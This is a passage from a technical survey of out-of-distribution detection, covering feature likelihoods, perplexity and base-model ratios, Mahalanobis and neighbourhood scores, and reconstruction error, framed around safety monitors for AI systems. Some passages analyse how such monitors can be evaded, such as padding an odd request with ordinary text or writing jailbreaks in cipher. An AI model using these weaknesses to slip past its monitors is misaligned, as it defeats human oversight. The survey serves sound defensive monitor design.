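Järve and colleagues tested whether likelihood works better on a network's internal features than on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the activations just before the final layer of ResNet-18 image classifiers. One of their scores is the log-likelihood from the probability-flow ODE. Another uses only the Gaussian density at the end of the ODE's path, assuming that unfamiliar inputs end up where this density is low.

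Their third score, called top-K diffusion loss, uses the diffusion model as a second classifier. The model's error at the highest noise level is computed for each of the ResNet's five most likely classes. These errors are turned into probabilities, and the score is the largest of them. The table compares the AUROC of these scores with that of the best of six existing detectors, and the best detector varies by column.

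| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Density at the end of the path | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Top-K diffusion loss | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Best of six existing detectors | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

On house numbers, the log-likelihood of features with CIFAR-10 as reference data had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.083 for Glow on pixels. Using features avoids the original failure in this case, but the comparison also changes the type of model. In addition, the ResNet was trained with CIFAR-10's class labels, while Glow was not.

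The result is fragile. On ImageNet-200, the log-likelihood did hardly better than chance on near-OOD images, while a single Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.71. The Gaussian took under a minute to fit on a laptop processor, and the diffusion model took about 19 hours on a graphics card. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. The top-K loss did much better, but it measures confidence about the class rather than likelihood, so it may fail to distinguish an ambiguous label from an unfamiliar input.

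A better-trained model may not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. AUROC was poor for the flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces, rose as likelihood improved, and eventually fell as it improved further. They also scored images with the loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a much larger image generator trained on ImageNet. This score detected images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures.

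The Diffusion Transformer also works on compressed representations, so avoiding pixels isn't enough by itself. Its representations have to keep enough detail to reconstruct the image, whereas a classifier's features can discard detail that doesn't help distinguish classes. This difference may explain why Järve and colleagues got good results on CIFAR-10, although no experiment here isolates it.

### Perplexity and the base-model ratio

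For text, the usual likelihood score is perplexity,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_t₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens. Without the division by T, the score mostly measures length. If each token costs 3 nats, a 300-token post costs 900 nats and a 20-token sentence costs 60, whatever they are about.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with long newsgroup posts as reference data and short sentences from film reviews as outliers. The plain likelihood from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, had an AUROC of 0.008. Perplexity removes the direct effect of length, but it still scores a common phrase about the wrong subject as more normal than a rare phrase about the right one.

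Zhang and colleagues proposed a ratio to correct for this. A developer fine-tunes a pretrained base model on the reference data and computes

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

They use the base model because OOD inputs to a language system are usually still human language, which a uniform distribution over strings of characters almost never produces.

The base model has also seen text like the reference data, which might seem to disqualify it as a stand-in for OOD text. But suppose its training text is a mixture, with a share λ from the reference distribution and the rest from everything else:

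p_base(x) = λ · p(x | ID) + (1 − λ) · p(x | OOD).

If the fine-tuned model has learned p(x | ID), dividing by it gives

S(x) = λ + (1 − λ) · p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

This score increases with the ideal ratio, so it ranks all inputs in the same order and has the same AUROC. The derivation assumes that both models are accurate and that future OOD inputs will resemble the rest of the pretraining text, with different kinds of text in roughly the same proportions.

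Take a model fine-tuned on recipes and two short texts, with one token per word. The probabilities are invented.

| Text | Model | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blanch the salsify" | Fine-tuned | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| "Blanch the salsify" | Base | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.00000002 |
| "Reset the password" | Fine-tuned | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |
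| "Reset the password" | Base | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

Under the fine-tuned model, the recipe has a perplexity of 46 and the password instruction has a perplexity of 37, so by perplexity the recipe is the less familiar text. The ratio is 0.002 for the recipe and 10 for the password instruction, which correctly ranks the password instruction as less familiar. "Salsify" is a rare word for both models, so most of its effect cancels in the ratio.

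In the newsgroup test, the ratio raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B from 0.008 to 1.000. It also helped with near-OOD requests to voice assistants and chatbots, raising AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993 on the SNIPS dataset and from 0.821 to 0.917 on CLINC150. An older method that uses the labels of the 150 known types of request reached 0.982 on CLINC150. The plain likelihood may have been a weak baseline, since the paper writes it with the symbol for the base model, which would mean the model was not fine-tuned on the reference data.

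On spam text messages, plain likelihood did better than the ratio, with an AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.866. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to avoid filters, so the messages are improbable under the base model too. When they fine-tuned the stand-in model on spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to 1.000. Jailbreaks written in cipher or with scrambled spelling may well cause the same problem, so a developer who expects them should probably keep a plain likelihood score alongside the ratio.

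Short inputs are also hard to score. Zhang and colleagues used a model fine-tuned for mathematics to separate mathematics questions from general questions in the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214, far below chance. They then had the fine-tuned model write an answer and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised AUROC to 0.739. With a model fine-tuned on law, however, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of only 0.392 on SQuAD 2.0, while the ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.908. A developer therefore has to test which part of the exchange to score.

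A guard model can't usually serve as the fine-tuned model in this ratio, because it learns to predict labels rather than text. The developer would need to fine-tune another copy of the base model on the text of the safe conversations.

### How averaging hides a few unusual tokens

The 400-token conversation described earlier had ten unusual tokens, each costing 6 nats more than normal, and they barely moved the average. How many would it take to raise an alarm? In general, k such tokens raise the average over T tokens by 6k/T. This has to stand out from the ordinary variation between safe conversations, which has two sources. Individual tokens vary, with a standard deviation s, and this largely averages out in long texts. Conversations also differ in subject and style, with a standard deviation τ, and that doesn't average out. To catch half of the unusual conversations at a 1% false positive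 rate, one needs roughly

6k/T = 2.33 · √(s²/T + τ²).

The table uses s = 2.5 nats and τ = 0.3 nats, which are assumed values, and treats tokens as independent.

| Length in tokens, T | Unusual tokens needed if τ = 0 | Unusual tokens needed if τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 400 | 19 | 50 |
| 1,600 | 39 | 190 |

When inputs differ in subject and style, the number needed grows almost in proportion to length. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding a strange request with pages of ordinary text. The base-model ratio should reduce the problem somewhat, because subjects that are hard for one model to predict tend to be hard for the other, so part of the variation cancels.

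Another remedy is to average over short windows and use the highest average. If the 400-token conversation is split into 20 separate windows of 20 tokens and all ten unusual tokens fall in one of them, that window averages (10 × 2 + 10 × 8)/20 = 5 nats. Each window needs a stricter threshold, because a false alarm in any of the 20 flags the whole conversation. A threshold of about 4.1 nats keeps the overall false alarm rate near 1%, so the detector catches this conversation. If the unusual tokens are split evenly between two windows, each averages only 3.5 nats and the detector misses the conversation. Overlapping windows would help when the unusual tokens are adjacent. Windows help little with the lie about the to-do list, because hardly any of its words are improbable.

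## Measuring distance and density in a foundation model's features

Much of an image's likelihood comes from fine detail that has little to do with what the image shows. A developer can avoid this by computing fairly simple statistics on a foundation model's features. Järve and colleagues' diffusion model lost to a single Gaussian on near-OOD images, which was an early hint that this might work.

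The developer runs every reference input x through a frozen encoder φ, stores the resulting vectors z = φ(x), typically several hundred numbers each, and fits a distance or a density to them. A new input goes through the same encoder, and its OOD score is its distance from the stored vectors or its negative log-density. This requires no labels or further training of the encoder. In their survey *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection*, Ren, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that a large encoder may be too slow for real-time use and that the detector depends directly on what the encoder represents.

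### Distances and densities

Plain Euclidean distance from the mean ignores how much the reference data vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

M²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose the features have two uncorrelated dimensions with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2,0) and (0,2) are both 2 units from the mean. But (2,0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is ordinary, while (0,2) has 2²/0.25 = 16, which puts it four standard deviations from the mean.

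Scoring inputs by their Mahalanobis distance M is equivalent to scoring them by likelihood under a Gaussian, because the negative log-density is M²/2 plus a constant. The ranking stays the same when the features are stretched or rotated, since the covariance Σ changes with them, but nonlinear changes alter it. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores therefore still applies.

If the reference data have class labels, the usual version fits a mean μ_c to each class and one shared covariance matrix, then takes the distance to the nearest class. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together:

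RM(z) = min_c M²_c(z) − M²_all(z).

Take two equally common classes centred on (−3,0) and (3,0), each with variance 1 in both dimensions. The data as a whole have variance 10 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The points (0,0) and (3,3) both have a squared distance of 9 from the nearest class. The relative score subtracts the point's squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, which gives 9 − 0 = 9 for (0,0) and 9 − 9.9 = −0.9 for (3,3), the same as for the centre of a class. Any departure in a direction that doesn't separate the classes cancels out. This is useful if such departures are background noise, but dangerous if the developer wanted to catch them.

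A single Gaussian also fails when the data form separate clusters. With reference points near −3 and near 3, it treats 0 as the most normal value of all. Three common alternatives avoid this:

- The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest reference vector. In the example, 0 is about 3 away from anything familiar. The developer has to store and search all the reference vectors, or a summary of them.
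- A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians, p(z) = Σ_k π_k N(z | μ_k, Σ_k), with weights π_k that sum to one. The score is −log p(z).
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the reference data. It maps each vector to ψ(z) in a larger space and minimises ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξ_i − ρ, subject to w·ψ(z_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0. The slack ξ_i lets some reference points fall outside, and ν sets how tolerant the boundary is of them. The score is ρ − w·ψ(z).

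The length of the feature vectors can distort any of these measures. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can keep lowering the loss on an image it already labels correctly by making the vector longer, so length is a poor indicator of how familiar the image is. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, scaled all vectors to length 1 before measuring nearest-neighbour distance. Average AUROC rose from 0.678 to 0.720 for one such classifier and from 0.632 to 0.705 for another. Encoders trained by contrastive self-supervision did not improve comparably. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the same rescaling consistently improved Mahalanobis scores across 44 image models, which they attribute to the rescaled features fitting a Gaussian better.

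### Forte and its four neighbourhood statistics

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *FORTE*, add a step between the features and the density. Their method, Forte, describes each input by how it sits among its neighbours and then asks whether that description is typical. (The detector in *Trust The Typical* is a version of Forte for text.)

Forte starts by embedding the images with three self-supervised encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone, and ViT-MSN, which learned to match partly hidden views of a picture. Around each of the m reference vectors it draws a ball that just reaches that vector's k-th nearest reference neighbour. It draws similar balls around the test vectors, using distances to other test vectors. Each test input then gets four numbers:

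- Precision is 1 if the input lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Recall is the share of reference vectors that lie inside the input's own ball.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the input, divided by km.
- Coverage is 1 if the nearest reference vector is closer than the input's k-th nearest test neighbour, and 0 otherwise.

Forte splits the reference data into thirds. One third serves as the reference, another stands in for incoming test data, and the last is kept for evaluation. To learn which values are normal, Forte fits a Gaussian mixture, a one-class SVM or a kernel density estimate (a smoothed histogram) to the statistics of the stand-in test data. Flagging every input with a precision of 0 would flag too many normal inputs. Ganguly and colleagues calculate that, for Gaussian features, an ID input has a precision of 1 with probability of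 about 1 − e^(−k), so when k = 1, about 37% of normal inputs fall outside every ball.

The table shows the paper's AUROC for the Gaussian-mixture version beside that of the best rival it lists. NINCO and SSB-Hard are sets of photographs chosen to be hard to distinguish from those in ImageNet.

| Reference data | Unfamiliar data | Forte | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.976 | 0.569 |
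| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 0.983 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard | 0.950 | 0.773 |

The four statistics alone probably don't explain the jump from 0.569 to 0.976 on CIFAR-100, because the competing method used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, while Forte used encoders trained on enormous collections of other images. A test on golden retrievers is a fairer comparison. It used real photographs as the reference and images generated by Stable Diffusion as the outliers. On images generated from the name of the breed, the same kinds of density model fitted directly to CLIP's features reached an AUROC of 0.757, and Forte reached 0.983. When Stable Diffusion only lightly altered real photographs, the density models reached 0.612 and Forte 0.683. The statistics therefore probably help, although Forte also used more encoders.

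Combining encoders helped most with near-OOD images. In one test, the reference images were cars and similar vehicles, and the outliers were other vehicles such as fire engines and tow trucks. CLIP alone had an AUROC of 0.888, DINOv2 alone 0.870, and the two together 0.914. The drop in false alarms was larger. To catch 95% of the outliers, Forte had to flag 61% of the normal vehicles with CLIP, 79% with DINOv2 and 27% with both. Adding the third encoder made no further difference.

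The main difficulty for a safety classifier is that two of the statistics depend on which other inputs arrive at the same time. Suppose the reference vectors are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k = 1, so every reference ball has radius 1.

| Input | Rest of the batch | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.6, 7, 7.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.4, 2.6, 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
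| 7 | 1.4, 2.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The input at 7 looks strange on all four measures when another outlier lies close by, at 7.2. When it is the only outlier among normal inputs, its ball is large enough to reach the reference data, so its recall and coverage look fairly normal. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make Forte a two-sample test, but argue that this is usually not a problem because real systems receive a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. That may be true for a large number of generated images. The argument is much less convincing for one odd conversation among a million ordinary ones. In that case, a developer might do better to keep only precision and density, which don't need a batch.

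### Road scenes with four encoders and five density models

Images in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 each show one centred object. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) tested feature-space scores on street scenes, where the unfamiliar part may be a small box on the road. It used the training images of Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, as reference data and the validation images as in-distribution test data.

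The study tested CLIP, DINO, DINOv2, and Grounding DINO, which is trained to find objects from text descriptions. It modeled each encoder's image features in five ways: the average cosine similarity to all the reference vectors, the cosine similarity to their mean, a one-class SVM, a Gaussian mixture, and a normalizing flow. The semantic shifts were real obstacles on the road and objects that an image generator had added to Cityscapes scenes. The covariate shifts were fog, rain, lens flare, snow, and night, some of them simulated.

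The table shows FPR95 with the flow for one version of each encoder. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as in-distribution.

| Encoder | Real obstacles | Painted-in objects | Light simulated fog | Dense simulated fog | Real night | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
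| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Grounding DINO did best in every column except real rain. It may do well on small objects because it was trained to locate objects, though the benchmark doesn't isolate that effect. Its 0.02 for painted-in objects is somewhat suspect, because the detector could be reacting to traces of the image generator. The same detector missed 16% of real obstacles.

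How much the density model matters depends on the encoder. For painted-in objects, Grounding DINO's features gave an AUROC of 0.60 with average cosine similarity, 0.76 with a Gaussian mixture and 0.99 with the flow. CLIP's features gave 0.93 or 0.94 with all five methods. Grounding DINO's features contained the information needed to detect these objects, but a simple similarity score couldn't use it.

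Keser and colleagues also compared encoders with the same architecture but different training. When a flow was fitted to the encoder's features, a SwinB network trained only to classify ImageNet had an AUROC of 0.86 on real obstacles, against 0.95 for the SwinB from Grounding DINO. In dense simulated fog, however, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 0.92 with a Gaussian mixture, while CLIP's ResNet-50 reached only 0.85. Training on captions may have made CLIP's features less sensitive to weather. Keser and colleagues describe their approach as detecting both new objects and changed conditions such as fog, but a developer who wants alarms only for new objects would count every alarm about fog as false.

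Keser and colleagues also tested whether networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a scene and ran them on photographs of Indian roads, which they ranked from most to least familiar by the flow's likelihood on Grounding DINO's features. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and true regions for each kind of object overlap. A network built on ResNet-50 scored 43.6% on all the photographs, 44.7% on the most familiar three quarters, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Two other networks showed the same trend.

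Unfamiliarity correlates loosely with error here, and the detector measures it without using the internals of the network it protects. Refusing three in four photographs improved performance by less than six percentage points, and the network still made many mistakes on the most familiar quarter. Keser and colleagues did not compare this with refusing the images on which the network was least confident.

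### Class names as reference data

CLIP can be used to detect out-of-distribution images without any reference images. Its text encoder turns the name of each known class into a vector, and an image gets a low out-of-distribution score if its vector has a high cosine similarity to at least one of these. In tests by Cappio Borlino and colleagues, this method had the best AUROC, 0.817, when the reference and test images differed in style, such as photographs and clip art, because a name carries no visual style. It did poorly on textures, aerial photographs and car models, whose names CLIP's text encoder handles badly. When the style stayed the same, using reference images instead of names worked much better. Names of harms such as "deception" may also work poorly, since they describe something abstract.

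### Frozen or fine-tuned encoders

Researchers long fine-tuned the encoder on the reference data routinely, and as late as 2021 the main findings concerned pretraining. Li and colleagues credit *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), among other work, with showing that larger models and more pretraining data improve detection. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal and colleagues (2023) questioned the fine-tuning itself and called pretrained language models "near perfect" for detecting text from another domain, which is far-OOD detection, the easier kind.

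Cappio Borlino and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino built a harder test for images. They took five datasets (textures, aerial photographs, scenes, cars and everyday objects), used about half of the classes in each as the reference and treated the other half as unfamiliar. In a second track, the reference and test images also differed in visual style. The table gives AUROC for DINOv2 with nearest-neighbour distance. For the last row, they averaged the weights of the frozen and fine-tuned networks, an idea from earlier work on robustness.

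| Encoder | New classes, same style | New classes, new style |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Fine-tuned on the reference data | 0.886 | 0.748 |
| Average of the two | 0.891 | 0.786 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with near-OOD images in the same style. In the new style, it raised AUROC but also raised the share of unfamiliar images that passed at the 95% threshold, from 80.8% to 83.2%. It had moved the peaks of the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images apart but made their ranges more alike, so more unfamiliar images ended up among the most normal-looking ones. Averaging the weights doesn't always help either, since it made two smaller models considerably worse than fine-tuning alone.

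On far-OOD images, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the reference, the frozen DINOv2 performed best on both measures. Scoring images by their distance to the average vector of each class gave an AUROC of 0.925 and let 31.6% of unfamiliar images pass. The best fine-tuned scores were 0.904 and 41.6%, and came from two different methods. Frozen encoders also need no further training, whereas fine-tuning took 48 training runs to fill one row of the main comparison.

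Newer work mostly favours frozen encoders. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several vision models without fine-tuning and finds that DINOv2 with nearest neighbours performs much better than the rest. It also reports that fine-tuning on the reference data doesn't reliably help when there are many varied classes. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, extend the case for frozen encoders to language as well as vision. They compare local detectors, which use the region around an input in feature space, with global ones, which model the reference data as a whole. Both kinds improve as the encoders grow, and the performance gap between them disappears.

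That last result may not hold everywhere. On the road scenes, changing the density model moved AUROC from 0.60 to 0.99 with the same encoder, and DINOv2 was often the weakest of the four encoders. A developer who needs to catch near-OOD inputs and has a stable format can reasonably try fine-tuning, but should check recall at the intended threshold before adopting it. Fine-tuning matters for language-model monitors because a guard model is itself a fine-tuned encoder, and Feng and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance on a guard model's activations.

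### What the features leave out

No score can recover a difference that the encoder doesn't represent. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small ResNet-18 trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because its training hadn't required it to distinguish the two. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

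To measure how much of a detector's error comes from ID and OOD images having indistinguishable features, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both. Unlike a real detector, the oracle has seen examples of the outliers it must detect. They treat its remaining error as irreducible and attribute it to indistinguishable features. On four networks trained on ImageNet, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from ID images, particularly those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes that ImageNet-1k lacks.

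The oracle's error is a good estimate of the lowest error most methods can achieve, but "irreducible" is too strong a word for it because the oracle is linear. If ID features filled a ball and OOD features surrounded it on every side, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate the two perfectly.

A second source of error is irrelevant features. Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance and counts them equally, whether or not they help to distinguish the outliers. Suppose OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by four standard deviations in one direction and not at all in the others. Distance along that direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.995. Summing the squared distance over 32 directions lowers the AUROC to about 0.88, and over 768 directions to about 0.61, because random variation in the irrelevant directions obscures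 the difference.

Li and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by again using OOD data that a real detector would not have. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on ID and OOD features together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 components that gave the best result. Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, which closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers. But the best directions depend on the kind of outlier. The 32 components that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, made little difference for the transformers or made detection slightly worse.

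Their experiment with a mixture model supports the same conclusion. They fitted the model behind the ordinary Mahalanobis score, which has one Gaussian per ImageNet class and a shared covariance matrix, to the features of a ResNet-50. They then made the model fit worse in small steps by blending the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally variable. At every step, the likelihood of ID data fell and the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose.

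The two-dimensional example from the start of this section suggests why. With the true variances of 4 and 0.25, the points (2,0) and (0,2) have squared distances of 1 and 16. Halfway to the identity matrix, the variances are 2.5 and 0.625, and the squared distances are 1.6 and 6.4. At the identity, both distances are 4. Blending reduces the weight of directions in which the reference data hardly vary. If those directions carry mostly noise, as they apparently did here, the model that fits the reference data less well detects out-of-distribution inputs better. This also casts some doubt on Müller and Hein's explanation for the benefit of rescaling. Rescaling works across many models, but a closer fit to a Gaussian can't be the whole reason if loosening the fit can help too.

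Larger encoders reduce both kinds of error slowly. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models, up to the largest DINOv2, ViT-G/14. Even with that model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD stayed above 5%, and the best of six real detectors did much worse than the oracle. An error of 5% means an AUROC of 0.95. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs followed normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about half of the unfamiliar inputs at a 1% false alarm rate.

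Large-scale pretraining can also inflate a detector's benchmark score. In a wider comparison of 54 models, which scored images by classifier confidence, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their accuracy barely changed. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so the test outliers were already in these models' pretraining data. Keser and colleagues chose their encoders partly to avoid such overlap. Overlap is much harder to rule out for a language model trained on most of the public web, and detection may be worse on truly new kinds of input than on the benchmark.

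A developer who can collect a few hundred examples of an expected kind of unfamiliar input can also use the oracle to decide whether to change the encoder or the score. If the oracle, a linear classifier on the frozen features, can't separate these examples from held-out reference data, a different encoder will probably help more than a better score. If the classifier separates them easily but the distance score doesn't, the features are adequate and the score weights the wrong directions.

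## Reconstructing the input and measuring the error

A distance score compares a new input with stored examples. Reconstruction methods compare it with a restored copy of itself. The developer damages or compresses an input x to get c(x), runs a model R that restores it, and takes the difference d between the original and the copy as the OOD score:

S(x) = d(x, R(c(x))).

If R has learned only from the reference data, it should restore similar inputs well and make other inputs more like the reference data. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show this with a diffusion model trained on faces. When they blanked out the middle of ordinary photographs, the model filled the gap with face-like shapes, so the copies looked quite different from the originals.

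### A model that restores everything detects nothing

The reconstruction task has to be hard enough that the model fails on unfamiliar inputs. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* that if the code is too short, even in-distribution images are rebuilt poorly, while if it is too long, the network can copy any image.

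The best size for this bottleneck varies with the data. Graham and colleagues enlarged an autoencoder that rebuilds images from a bank of stored patterns. Its AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.915 with clothing as the reference data and handwritten digits as the outliers, but fell from 0.986 to 0.893 with house numbers as the reference data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers.

A broadly trained model makes the problem worse, as an example with one-dimensional inputs shows. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0,1), an outlier has the value 6, and we damage each input by adding Gaussian noise with variance s². A restorer trained on data from N(0,v) minimizes its average squared error by multiplying the noisy value by v/(v + s²).

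| Restorer's training data | Noise variance | Mean squared error, ID inputs | Mean squared error, outlier at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), the reference data | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| N(0,1), the reference data | 1 | 0.50 | 9.25 |
| N(0,100), much broader data | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With very little noise, either restorer copies every input. With more noise, the restorer trained on reference data moves the outlier halfway to zero, so the outlier can be detected from its error. The broadly trained restorer leaves the outlier almost where it was, because 6 is an ordinary value in its training data. Adding more noise doesn't fix this. At a noise variance of 100, the broadly trained restorer's error is about 25 on a typical reference input and 34 on the outlier, and the random variation in each error is larger than the difference between them.

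By the same reasoning, an image generator trained on much of the web would probably restore house numbers about as well as animals. The experiments below don't test this, because their diffusion models were trained on the reference data or something very similar. A developer using a foundation model would presumably have to fine-tune it on the reference data, hide a large part of the input, or steer the restoration towards the classifier's predicted label.

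### Denoising from many noise levels

In a diffusion model, the amount of noise acts as the bottleneck, so the developer can change it without retraining. Graham and colleagues used this to avoid choosing a single size:

1. Mix the image with noise at 100 strengths, from slight to total.
2. Starting from each noisy version, run the diffusion model until it produces a clean image.
3. Compare each of the 100 copies with the original in two ways, by mean squared pixel error and by LPIPS, which compares the two images' features inside an image classifier.
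4. Express each of the 200 differences in standard deviations from its average on held-out reference images, and take the mean.

With a model trained on house numbers, copies of new house numbers still resembled the originals after 500 to 600 of the 1,000 noise steps. Copies of other images began to look wrong after about 100 steps and barely resembled the originals by step 400.

The table gives AUROC for this method, for an ordinary autoencoder, and for a diffusion model that starts from a single noise level.

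| Reference data | Unfamiliar data | Autoencoder | One noise level | 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.632 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.974 |

The version with one noise level uses only pixel error, so the last two columns differ in the error measure as well as the number of levels. When Graham and colleagues used pixel error alone at all 100 levels, AUROC on house numbers was 0.402, hardly better than the 0.378 from a single level. LPIPS alone gave 0.985. On this pair, nearly all of the improvement came from changing the error measure.

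The method also did well on medical scans. Graham and colleagues trained a model on each of six kinds of scan, such as hand X-rays and chest CTs, and used the other five as outliers. The lowest AUROC was 0.993, but scans of different organs by different machines are easy to tell apart.

### Pixel error and perceptual distance

The autoencoder's AUROC of 0.032 means it almost always restored house numbers better than CIFAR-10 photographs. Plain images are easy to restore, much as they are easy for a likelihood model to predict. As an example, we can compare two images of four pixels each, with brightness from 0 to 1, where the reference data are photographs of clothes.

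| Image | Original | Restored copy | Mean squared pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt (ID) | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Blank wall (OOD) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.01 |

The model shifted the shirt's stripes by one pixel, which few people would notice, and added faint stripes to the wall. The shirt is 36 times as unfamiliar as the wall when measured by pixel error.

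A perceptual distance compares features of the images instead. One crude feature is the average difference between neighbouring pixels. For the shirt, this difference is 0.6 in both the original and the copy, so the distance is 0. For the wall, it rises from 0 in the original to 0.2 in the copy, so the distance is 0.2, and the wall now correctly ranks as less familiar than the shirt.

LPIPS does this with many learned features. In tests by Liu and colleagues, which restored hidden parts of images, switching from pixel error to LPIPS raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.155 to 0.992. But LPIPS isn't always better. With CIFAR-10 as the reference data and celebrity faces as the outliers, Graham and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.703 from pixel error and 0.505, about chance, from LPIPS. This is a good reason to combine the two measures, as their method does.

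Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Perceptual Distance* that any measure of visual similarity can mislead, because an unfamiliar image may have the same local textures as the reference data. In the four-pixel example, a zebra reconstructed with its stripes one pixel out of place would also have a distance of 0.

Fang, Yang and colleagues compare the original and the copy inside the classifier that the detector protects. One part of their score is based on the Mahalanobis distance between the classifier's feature vectors for the two images, and the other compares how certain the classifier is about each image. They report better detection on ImageNet-1K than both earlier diffusion methods and methods without diffusion. But the score can still miss differences that the classifier's features don't capture. The small network that represented dogs and cats almost identically would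 presumably give a dog and its cat-like copy nearly the same features, so the distance would be small.

### Hiding part of the image

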